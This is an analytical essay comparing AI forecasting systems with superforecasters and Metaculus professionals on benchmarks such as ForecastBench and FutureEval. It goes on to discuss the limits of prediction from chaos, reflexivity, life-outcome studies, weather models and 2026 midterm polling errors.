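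Search matters a great deal. According to Metaculus, a forecasting platform, removing search from the Bridgewater system made its Brier score 3.6 times as high in a live test. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025, giving them only the wording of Polymarket questions. On recent events, the best model scored 0.183, which is better than the 0.216 it would have scored by always giving the overall frequency of "yes". Newer Claude models did no better than older ones.

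Some developers also train models on resolved questions. Foresight-32B, a small model trained this way, scored 0.179 on questions it hadn't seen, compared with 0.211 for a much larger model without the training. But Metaculus found that no small model with this kind of training had matched the best general models of the time.

Tests on past events can overstate an AI system's forecasting ability, because the system may have learned the outcome in training or come across it while searching. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. The most trustworthy tests therefore use questions about events that haven't happened yet.

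### Level with superforecasters on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is the best-known test of this kind. Each round has 500 questions, half of each type:

- *Dataset questions* are about regularly updated statistics, such as stock prices, interest rates and counts of armed conflict.
- *Market questions* come from Polymarket and other forecasting platforms. Forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due.

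The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered later sets. Raw Brier scores would reward whoever got the easier questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reconstructed the method from the published code. For market questions on the main leaderboard, it is a subtraction:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score on the same questions

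The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's best system is slightly better, with an adjusted score of −0.0220. Dataset questions have no market price, so their difficulty has to be estimated from how well other forecasters did on them.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters across both types of question. The leading system, Cassi, had a *p*-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had *p*-values between 0.14 and 0.16. A trend line from October 2025 had projected parity in November 2026, so parity seems to have arrived about four months early.

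A high *p*-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, because a small sample can hide a real difference. The AI systems' scores are now level with a human benchmark that is itself very uncertain, because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. The 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' advantage over the market runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354.

### Nearly level with professionals on Metaculus

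Metaculus compares AI systems with new human forecasts in each of its FutureEval tournaments. A team of ten professionals, chosen from the platform's top forecasters, answers some of the same questions as the bots, which can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares the two teams. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × (ln *b* − ln *h*)

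where *b* is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability the humans gave. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −1.25 means about 1% less.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
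| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots' improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be chance, but the remaining gap between them and the professionals is too small to measure. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a *p*-value of 0.935 for the summer difference, which implies a standard error of about 3 points. The bots could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points worse than the professionals to 6 points better.

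In the spring tournament, which had 99 shared questions, the standard error of the gap was 1.8 points. If the true gap is 1.25 points, a comparison would need about 840 questions for the gap to be twice its standard error. At 300 questions a year, collecting that many would take less than three years, whereas telling two good presidential forecasters apart could take a century or more.

Individual professionals still forecast better than individual bots, but their lead is shrinking. According to Metaculus, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Adding weaker bots to a team doesn't help, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Professionals also use language models, so the comparison isn't purely between humans and machines.

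People and bots compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. In the summer of 2025, one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th out of 551. On 20 August 2026, while that summer's cup was still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these standings. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that finished third in the spring cup. With hundreds of entrants, some of the leaders will have been lucky, but luck is a less likely explanation for five bots in the top ten than for one in first place. By November, Alexander counted the cup among the contests in which AI equals or beats the best humans.

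### Is the comparison fair?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the most detailed criticism of the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but others can check most of its objections.

One criticism of ForecastBench is that its human forecasts are two years old. Thirty-nine superforecasters made them on a single occasion, working mostly alone and with little updating. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, and both practices improve accuracy. The benchmark therefore probably underestimates how accurate they can be.

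The adjustment compares each forecaster with the market at the time, so the age of the forecasts matters less than it seems to. But this assumes that markets are as hard to beat now as they were in 2024. If they have become more accurate, the adjustment underrates the AI systems, and if they have become less accurate, it overrates them. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026, which would remove this uncertainty. FutureEval already uses new human forecasts, and its results also show a near tie. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that professionals led the bots by a large margin, but that finding covers tournaments only up to mid-2025, and there have been two since.

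Good Judgment also objects that many questions reward looking up data. This is clearly true of dataset questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that AI may have an advantage on them. In July, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgment about new events. But one of its examples of a market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and Good Judgment points out that a forecaster can answer this largely from climate data.

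Many market questions are also nearly settled by the time anyone forecasts them. Dominus found that half had a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%. People write FutureEval's questions by hand, so it provides a partial check. In the spring, the bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numerical questions and lost by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions. This result fits the objection, but there were only 21 numerical questions, and Metaculus warns against reading much into the difference.

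The most serious objection is that AI systems may simply copy the market price. In an earlier test, the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus tested this objection using 423,396 forecasts that had resolved by August 2026. ForecastBench also publishes scores on an index from 0 to 100, on which higher is better and always answering 50% would earn 50:

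| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Typical basic model, without the price | 51.5 |
| Typical basic model, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Basic models depend heavily on the market price and would do better if they copied it exactly. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. But copying can't explain Cassi's score, because even a system that copied the latest price on the day its forecast was due would have an adjusted score of zero, and Cassi's is better. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some referred to them in their reasoning.

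The evidence that anyone beats the market is still modest. With 527 forecasters, a few will appear to beat it by luck, and none passes a test that corrects for this. Cassi and the superforecasters pass a test without that correction, with *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks the uncorrected test is fair for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis.

Trading profits would be more direct evidence. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. However, founders who lost money have less reason to mention it, and a trader can profit from small, neglected markets without forecasting better than the prices in large ones. The Bridgewater system did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. Averaging its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone,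 so its forecasts contained some information that the market's lacked.

An AI forecaster can improve on a market price and still keep most of the price's error. If traders give a candidate a 70% chance because of biased polls, an AI that raises the forecast to 72% after reading local news has added information without removing the bias.

A near tie might also mean that both sides are close to the limit of what anyone can predict. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that AI will become only slightly better than people at forecasting, because most outcomes people care about are close to chance. The scores alone can't show whether this argument is right.

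### What happens when outcomes are rare?

The benchmarks get their statistical power from questions that resolve quickly. There is much less evidence on questions where forecasters can rarely learn from similar outcomes.

| Kind of question | How often similar outcomes arrive | How AI compares with the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stock prices and other statistics | Daily to monthly | Probably better |
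| Events in the next few months | Often, though each event happens once | About equal |
| US interest rate decisions | Eight times a year | Level with the market, possibly behind superforecasters |
| Conditional questions | Only when the condition comes true | Probably worse |
| US national elections | Every two or four years | Too few outcomes to tell |
| Events ten years away | Not before the 2030s | No results |

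AI looks strongest where outcomes are frequent. This could be because frequent outcomes let developers correct their systems, or because there is hardly any evidence for the other rows.

The interest rate result comes from a Financial Times test that Good Judgment summarizes. An AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's decisions from November 2024 onwards and did about as well as the market. Its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters beat the market, for example by holding at a 100% chance of a cut before the September 2025 cut, while the market was in the low 90s. But the Fed made only about 14 scheduled decisions between November 2024 and the middle of 2026, and nearby decisions are closely related. The test was also retrospective, though it had controls to keep the AI from learning the outcomes.

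A *conditional question* asks what will happen if something else happens first, such as how the stock market would react if control of Congress changed parties. If the condition doesn't come true, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions around late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters, but they were waiting for a new benchmark to measure the gap.

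Questions about cause and effect are harder still. Democrats might win an election because the economy is bad, so a bad economy after their victory wouldn't show that they had caused it. The institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study AI forecasts of this kind. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which is impossible with a real election.

FutureEval covers 17 subjects, including elections, but the 99 shared questions in the spring would provide only about six per subject if spread evenly. With six questions, the difference between the teams would have a standard error of about 7 points, much larger than the overall gap. Li and colleagues' results show how unstable scores on small groups of questions are. Geopolitics was the best subject for one model and the worst for another, with Claude Opus 4.1 scoring 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scoring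 0.229 on the same 34 questions.

AI systems also made the same mistakes as people about the pace of AI progress, a fast-changing subject, as their 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem showed. They did so despite strong average scores on short questions.

### Did AI predict the 2026 midterms?

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) includes dated predictions about the midterms from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, three companies that build AI forecasters. Bright Line Watch surveys political scientists about American democracy, and it asked how the election would be conducted, not who would win.

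*A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (Bright Line Watch, 2026) reports forecasts from political scientists, human forecasters on Metaculus and AI forecasters. The Metaculus forecasters and the political scientists, whose forecasts were corrected for past pessimism, saw little chance that two or more losing candidates in competitive Senate or governor's races would refuse to concede. The AI forecasters thought it more likely. All three groups considered it extremely unlikely that anyone would block the certification of a result because of fraud or foreign interference. Mantic's forecasts were made on 16 June and the Metaculus figures were taken on 11 August, so differences between them may partly reflect newer information.

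Morris and Good Judgment left AI out of their comparisons of who predicted the winners. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave several winning Democrats a higher chance than Polymarket did, including 52% against 43% in Iowa and 85% against 74% in Ohio. They might have noticed the polls' bias, but Democrats beat their polls almost everywhere, so any forecaster who leaned slightly more Democratic than the market would have done better in many races at once.

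The closest thing to an AI forecast of the midterm result is an informal test in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026). Two weeks before the vote, Wheeler told ten chatbots to read the polls, the betting markets and his own election model, then predict who would control Congress. All ten correctly predicted that Democrats would win both the House and the Senate.

Wheeler then asked the chatbots again, telling them not to use polls, markets or forecasts. All ten still gave Democrats a 68% to 92% chance of winning the House, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. But six now predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate, with probabilities of 55% to 65%. One of the six based its answer on the 2024 Senate map instead of the 2026 one.

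The test has weaknesses. Wheeler reports only one answer per chatbot in each condition, and telling a model to ignore polls doesn't erase what it has already learned. Perplexity, which searches the web automatically, had access to the current figures the second time. Still, the result suggests that the chatbots agreed at first mainly because they drew on the same sources. Li and colleagues similarly found that different models' squared errors on recent events had an average correlation of 0.62. If the chatbots' errors were that strongly correlated, ten chatbots would provide about as much information as 1.5 independent forecasters.

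Using the polls helped the chatbots because the polls showed the right winner in the Senate. Wheeler asked only who would win, so the answers don't show whether any chatbot detected the bias in the polls. To show that, a chatbot would have had to predict before the vote that Democrats would win by more than the polls indicated.

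## How much of the future is unpredictable for everyone?

The near tie between AI systems and the best human forecasters could mean that both are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, or only that they rely on the same information. Three things can defeat a forecaster of any intelligence:

- *Chance.* The outcome isn't settled yet when the forecaster has to commit. Nobody can know when a particular radioactive atom will decay.
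- *Sensitivity.* The outcome depends on details too small for anyone to measure, such as the exact angle at which a pinball hits a bumper.
- *Reaction.* People hear the forecast and change what they do.

A polling bias that pollsters can't detect isn't unpredictable for everyone, because somebody could in principle find out the views of the people who didn't answer the poll.

### What does a better measurement buy?

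In a *chaotic* system, small differences grow exponentially, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. Suppose a forecaster knows the laws of such a system perfectly but measures its starting state with a small error, and the error doubles every two days:

error after *t* days = starting error × 2^(*t*/2)

If the forecaster measures the starting state a thousand times as precisely, the error has to double about ten times to get back to its old size, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. That extends useful forecasts by about 20 days. The next thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. Forecasting a full year further ahead would require a measurement about 10⁵⁵ times as precise.

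Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits what even an arbitrarily intelligent system could predict. The post introduces a series on chaos by the research group AI Impacts. In the series' main example, the uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks, so AI Impacts concludes that nobody could predict the ball's path any further. By the same arithmetic, someone who measures the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimeter can predict three or four bounces, and measuring it a million times as precisely adds only eight or nine more.

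Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Chicago on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson expect a superintelligence to be better than people at finding such patterns. They add that in some chaotic systems the patterns themselves change unpredictably, which would rule out even these forecasts.

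It is much less clear how far this applies to people. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks can behave either chaotically or non-chaotically. It is still unknown whether a whole brain amplifies atomic uncertainty into different decisions, though Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important human behavior unpredictable.

Even if they are right, unpredictability in individual brains doesn't by itself make an election unpredictable. If each of 150 million voters chose by flipping a coin, a candidate's share would typically differ from 50% by only 0.004 percentage points. Chaos or chance can move the result by 2 or 3 points only if it affects millions of voters in the same way, for example through a late scandal.

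Some critics accept this limit on prediction but think it matters little. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that an expert pinball player doesn't predict 12 bounces, but keeps the ball where they can control it. The post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* similarly argues that chaos wouldn't stop an AI from outsmarting people. Both arguments are about what an AI could achieve, and neither shows that a chaotic system would be any easier to forecast.

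### Why have weather forecasts kept improving?

The atmosphere is the classic example of chaos, yet Bauer (2015) reports that forecasts three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade. A six-day forecast became as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Heninger and Johnson suspect that this steady progress required exponentially more computing power, as we would expect from the doubling example.

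AI models have since added to these gains. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) runs an AI system alongside its physics-based one and reports that the AI system is up to 20% better on many measures. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google DeepMind's model has predicted storm tracks better than the official US forecasts for the second hurricane season in a row.

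Frequent outcomes gave AI models something to learn from. DeepMind's GraphCast trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015, which contain about 54,000 states of the global atmosphere, one every six hours. Consecutive states are closely related, so they amount to far fewer independent examples, but still vastly more than a few dozen elections.

Forecasters who see outcomes frequently can also learn which changes work. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes a 10% reduction in errors for surface temperature and wind speed. If pollsters cut their typical error by 10%, from 3 points to 2.7, they would need to compare the old and new methods directly over about 240 elections to have a 95% chance of detecting the improvement. A weather service collects 240 daily results in eight months, from thousands of places.

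Weather forecasting has benefited from satellites, faster computers and already known, unchanging physics, as well as from daily outcomes. Knowing the physics is most valuable where outcomes are rare. Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, describes a May 2026 paper in *Science Advances* in which a physics-based model consistently beat three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Google's cyclone model has a similar weakness. In a test on 385 storms, it beat the US government's models one to five days ahead but tended to underestimate storms' peak strength, according to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026).

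Nobody knows exactly how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual figure of two weeks to a 1966 report in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, measurements ten times more accurate would add about 17 days. But Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that such measurements would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days in total. One likely reason is that very small errors grow faster than large ones.

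Vonich and Hakim then used hindsight to try to forecast beyond the two-week limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the atmospheric conditions from which GraphCast began until its forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the error at ten days by 86%. In 61 forecasts that they fitted to 32 days of weather, predictions of large-scale pressure patterns stayed usefully accurate for about 27 days.

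This doesn't mean that anyone can forecast 27 days ahead, because finding the right adjustments required knowing the later weather. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting states into a different AI model, its error fell by at most 21%, so many of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. Still, the experiment is a good reason to treat the two-week limit as an estimate.

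### What if people react to the forecast?

The weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but voters might. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but her supporters grow complacent, and each point by which a forecast exceeds 50% costs her half a point. If a forecaster publishes 52%, she gets 51%. The forecast *f* that comes true has to satisfy

*f* = 52 − 0.5 × (*f* − 50)

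which gives about 51.3%. A forecaster who knows how voters react can publish that figure and be right. But they would have to learn the size of the reaction from past elections, which are few, and voters may react differently next time.

Sometimes no published forecast can be right. Suppose drivers trust a service that predicts whether a bridge will be jammed. If it predicts a jam, they stay away and the bridge is clear, but if it predicts a clear bridge, they all come and jam it. A probability forecast only partly solves the problem. If announcing a chance of *p* makes the true chance 1 − *p*, the only calibrated forecast is 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a forecast with no skill.

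A forecaster who keeps a prediction private prevents people from reacting to it, so reactions limit what forecasters can usefully announce more than what they can know. Reactions can also make good forecasts look bad. Yan and Rahal hope that accurate predictions will help governments prevent bad outcomes in people's lives, but each outcome they prevented would count as a forecasting error.

### Can anyone predict how a child will turn out?

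The Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict American children's lives, is one of the best tests of how predictable people are. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results from 160 teams. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, from the child's birth to age nine. The teams also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and predicted the same outcomes for the rest.

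The score was *R*², which compares a forecaster's squared error with that of someone who predicts the average for everybody:

*R*² = 1 − (forecaster's squared error / squared error of always predicting the average)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who always predicts the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent's layoff. Even a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if the forecaster had always predicted the average.

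Complex methods hardly helped. The best entries were only somewhat better than a model with four variables, which itself beat many of the teams. Those variables were the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something closely related.

A changing process can't explain these poor results. All the children were born around the same time, so the patterns that teams learned from one half of the families should have held for the other half, whereas real forecasters have to apply patterns from earlier people to later ones.

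Besides Lola and Charles, Lundberg and colleagues found other surprises among the 40 families they interviewed. Bella had a happy childhood, but after the data ended her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Another girl, Hennessey, said in the survey at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In fact, the two physically fought, and her mother sometimes threw her out. The algorithm predicted a grade average of 2.71, but she reported 1.25. A more detailed question might have improved that prediction.

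The interviews can't show how much of the total error came from each cause. Forty families are too few, and people can find a plausible story for almost any outcome afterwards. To reduce this risk, the main interviewer in each case didn't know the child's grades or the prediction. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The factors that mattered differed from child to child. One boy, for example, had a landlord who built him a home gym.

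Collecting more variables also leaves fewer people with each combination of values. If each of the 12,942 variables had just two possible values, there would be far more combinations than people who have ever lived, so an algorithm could never learn the typical outcome for each combination.

### Do newer AI models do better?

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 484 outcomes for the same families and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median *R*² was 0.03, and the median improvement over a single-variable model was 0.01. The most predictable outcomes were stable ones, such as height and whether the child's parents were married to each other. But the researchers used conventional machine learning methods and didn't test newer AI models designed for such data.

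Two other studies did test language models. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) ran a contest to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. They scored entries by *F1*, which combines the share of actual births that a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany and had it predict what would happen to a person next.

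| Task | Best conventional method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch births, from government records | F1 of 0.59 | F1 of 0.57 |
| Next event in a German life | 58.2% correct | 61.6% correct |
| Next event and the age at which it happens | 15.0% correct | 35.3% correct |

The language model's large advantage in predicting age suggests that the older methods were well below the limit on that task. But Liu and colleagues chose the competing methods themselves, while the Dutch models had to beat entries from rival teams. Some events in the German data, such as finishing military service after starting it, also follow predictable schedules.

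### Why is irreducible error hard to measure?

Researchers can observe a forecaster's total error, but not how much of it is irreducible. The best score so far therefore gives an upper estimate of irreducible error, and the estimate falls whenever someone forecasts better. The best *R*² for grades is 0.19, so at most about 81% of the variation is irreducible, and the true figure could be much lower.

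When many forecasters reach the same score and then stop improving, they may have hit the limit of what can be predicted. In the Fragile Families Challenge, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. In the Dutch contest, the top five models that used government records all missed the same 21% of people who had a child, and combining models didn't help. Training on more than about 100,000 people hardly improved the results.

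But the Dutch contest also shows why such a plateau can be misleading. Other teams used a survey, which gave them only 987 people to learn from instead of the 4 million in the government records. When Sivak and colleagues compared the best model of each kind on the same people, the survey model was more accurate. Its great advantage was that the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. The plateau arose because the government records lacked such information.

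Political forecasters who all read the same polls may get similar scores because they have reached the limit of what polls can predict. Their similar scores are therefore only weak evidence that people are already near the limit of how well politics can be predicted.

Estimating how much error is irreducible requires a model of the chance involved. Sivak and colleagues could build one because biologists know a lot about conception. They simulated people whose births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and luck, including when a couple conceives and whether the pregnancy succeeds. Even the best model of this simulated population had an F1 of 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey data, depending on how many births come from failed contraception, compared with 0.76 for the best real entry.

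Known biological luck therefore explains part of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. The remaining gap of 0.10 to 0.18 could come from poor data, poor methods or other kinds of luck. The ceiling is also inexact, because the simulation treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as luck, although doctors could measure some of them, and leaves out chance events such as a couple splitting up.

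Meteorologists can do something similar by running a weather model twice from slightly different starting conditions and measuring how long the runs take to diverge. In experiments that Vonich and Hakim cite, the runs diverged after about 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. The method is only as accurate as the model, and nobody can model voters nearly as accurately as the atmosphere.

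Researchers have an upper estimate of the irreducible error in election forecasts but no good lower one. Much of the polls' error on the day before a vote probably comes from missing information, though, because most people have already decided whether to vote and for whom.

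## How could a more intelligent forecaster get round the missing data?

If much of the error in election forecasts comes from missing information, a more intelligent forecaster could try to make up for it by getting more out of the evidence everyone already has, working out what is distorting that evidence, collecting new evidence, simulating the people missing from the data, or admitting how much they don't know.

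### Getting more out of the same evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, has made the best-known argument that people waste most of the evidence they have. His essay *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) starts with a story in which Albert Einstein is asked how he would react if observations of the 1919 eclipse contradicted general relativity. Einstein answered that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky thinks this confidence was reasonable. Picking out one theory from 100 million possibilities takes about 27 *bits* of evidence, each of which rules out half of the remaining candidates. If Einstein had enough evidence to single out general relativity, he already had most of what he needed to be confident in it.

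Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) takes the idea further with a story set in a world where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale. Stars brighten and dim in a sequence that spells out a binary message containing pictures of another world, and people work out a great deal about that world's physics from very few of them. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists but was still extremely inefficient in absolute terms, and a large enough team of brilliant people could discover something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two images.

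Yudkowsky is surely right that people overlook a lot. Todd, for example, underestimated AI progress partly because he hadn't fully appreciated that it was steady on a logarithmic scale, even though the data showing this were public.

But the argument holds only if the data contain the evidence. The number of bits by which data favor one explanation over another is the base-2 logarithm of how many times as likely the data are under the first as under the second. In the example of the two worlds with the same poll, the data were equally likely in both, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Einstein, or a whole civilization of Einsteins, would therefore have got zero bits from that poll. Information theorists have proved more generally that no calculation on a set of data can increase the information the data contain about the world, a result called the *data processing inequality*.

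A few pictures of moving objects can reveal a lot about things nobody has photographed, because the same physical laws govern both. Polls are a much poorer source, since no known law connects the opinions of people who answer them to the opinions of people who don't.

A real survey from 2026 shows the same difficulty. *The big unknown behind Democrats' polling leads* (Pandey, Contreras and Caputo, 2026) reports that Douglas Rivers, chief scientist at the polling firm YouGov, tried several ways of identifying likely voters in a September survey. The Democrats' lead ranged from 6 to 16 points depending on the method. Rivers called the 16-point lead "almost certainly an overstatement", and he was right, since Democrats went on to win by about 14. But 16 was much closer than 6, and a forecaster who chose the midpoint, 11, would have missed by 3 points, assuming opinion didn't change after September.

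To choose well between 6 and 16, a forecaster had to know who would turn out. A closer reading of the answers could have helped only if they contained some sign of this. Better analysis can only use the information in the data, and the data may contain none about a hidden bias.

### Working out what is distorting the polls

Forecasters can also use what they know about pollsters and voters to reason about which way the polls are likely to be wrong. The 2026 midterms are a good test of this, because several people published their reasoning before the vote.

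On 15 September, Morris argued that polls might be underestimating Democrats. Two days later, in the podcast *The blue wave is getting bigger* (Morris, 2026), he said that the conventional wisdom about polling error might be backwards. He was concerned that some disappointed Trump voters no longer admitted voting for Trump, which would distort weights based on recalled votes. He had no direct measurement of this, so he combined his August poll with published research on how often people misreport their votes. He estimated that the effect was reducing the Democrats' lead in the polls by about 0.8 points.

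Rothschild reports that The Washington Post warned of a different problem in October, which was that a collapse in turnout among Trump voters could make polls modeled on the 2024 electorate underestimate Democrats. Morris settled on a very similar explanation after the election.

The economist Robert Frank reached the same conclusion in a third way in Talking Points Memo's *Why Current Polling Averages May, in Fact, Understate Democratic Support*. About 8% of likely voters were undecided in one poll, and Frank thought nearly all of them disapproved of Trump and had friends who did too. If 6 of those 8 percentage points went to Democrats instead of 4, the Democratic margin would grow by 4 points.

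Other people argued the reverse:

- In August the Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini showed that summer polls of Senate races had overestimated Democrats by about 6 points over the previous four election cycles.
- Crilly (2026), in *Why angry ex-Trumpers could be skewing midterm polls*, reported in mid-October that some pollsters thought their samples contained too many disenchanted Trump voters, which would exaggerate Democratic support.
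- The pollster Frank Luntz warned that Trump voters were still missing from the polls, according to Clark (2026), in *Luntz*.
- Four days before the election, Bolt (2026), in *The Washington Post Just Gave Republicans Another Reason*, reported that the Post had found Republicans underrepresented in midterm polls. If so, the same newspaper had given its readers reasons to expect a miss in either direction within a month.

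Morris thought disenchanted Trump voters were making polls too Republican by denying they had voted for Trump, while the pollsters in Crilly's article thought these voters were making polls too Democratic by answering more often than loyal Trump voters. The political scientist Matthew Tyler told Pandey and colleagues that weighting could add to a Democratic bias if the Republicans who answer polls are more willing to vote Democratic than those who don't.

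Both effects could have been real. After the election, Morris found slightly more Trump voters switching to Democrats in his final poll than in a survey of actual voters. The difference was within the margin of error, but it was in the direction the pollsters in Crilly's article would have expected. A forecaster therefore had to estimate the size of each effect and add them up.

| When | Source of the error | Party underestimated | Estimated size |
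|---|---|---|---|
| August | The usual error of summer Senate polls (Ruffini) | Republicans | 6 points |
| September | Trump voters who deny their past vote (Morris) | Democrats | 0.8 |
| 19 October | Undecided voters (Frank) | Democrats | About 4 |
| Late October | Trump voters who deny their past vote (Nuttycombe and Foley) | Democrats | 1 to 2 |
| 28 October | Too few Trump voters from Republican areas (Morris) | Republicans | About 1 |

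Morris's own two estimates nearly cancel out. By 29 October he had published two articles on why polls might be too low for Democrats and two on why they might be too high. In *Every way the polls could be wrong, in one chart*, Morris (2026) told readers he could predict little about the direction of the error, so his September warning looks more prophetic now than it did to him then.

### Could a careful reader have told which warning was right?

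A careful reader could have discounted some of the warnings, most easily Ruffini's. In *Are the polls overestimating Democrats again?*, Morris (2026) compared each year's bias in the same kind of August polls, going back to 1998, with the average bias of the previous four cycles. The four-cycle average had the right direction in 10 of 14 cycles, a result that random guessing would equal or beat about 9% of the time, but it missed the size of the bias by 2.5 points on average. In 2014 it implied that polls were understating Democrats by 2 points when they were overstating them by 7, so adjusting for it would have increased the error.

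Some evidence also indicated that the polls were too low for Democrats. Polls had underestimated Democrats in New Jersey and Virginia a year earlier, and Virginia's 2025 voters had supported Harris in 2024 at a higher rate than the state as a whole. This suggested that Trump's voters were less likely to turn out when he wasn't on the ballot. But Republicans had become somewhat less likely than Democrats to answer telephone surveys, and polls had underestimated Republicans in the last three presidential elections.

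In October, a fair estimate of the chance that polls were underestimating Democrats might have been 60% or 65%. This is hard to judge now without being influenced by the result, but a forecaster who gave a much higher figure would have had to discount some good opposing arguments.

A modest lean like this is worth little. Suppose a forecaster knows that the polls will be off by 3 points and gives a probability *q* to one direction. The best correction is 3 × (2*q* − 1) points, and the typical error that remains is

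3 × √(1 − (2*q* − 1)²)

A forecaster who is 65% confident about the direction of the polls' error should adjust the polls by 0.9 points, which reduces the typical error from 3 points to 2.86. With 80% confidence, the typical error falls to 2.4 points. To halve the error, the forecaster would need to be about 93% confident, and that confidence would have to be justified.

A warning can also be right about the direction of an error but wrong about its cause. Morris, the Post and Frank each gave a different reason why polls might underestimate Democrats. Morris wrote afterwards that he hadn't expected "to be quite this right". His estimate of 0.8 points was a small part of the 5-point miss. His own final poll, which used recalled-vote weights, had Democrats ahead by 12 points, closer to the result than the average poll. Morris and Nir (2026) still defend weighting by past vote in *How the polls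 underestimated the Democrats*.

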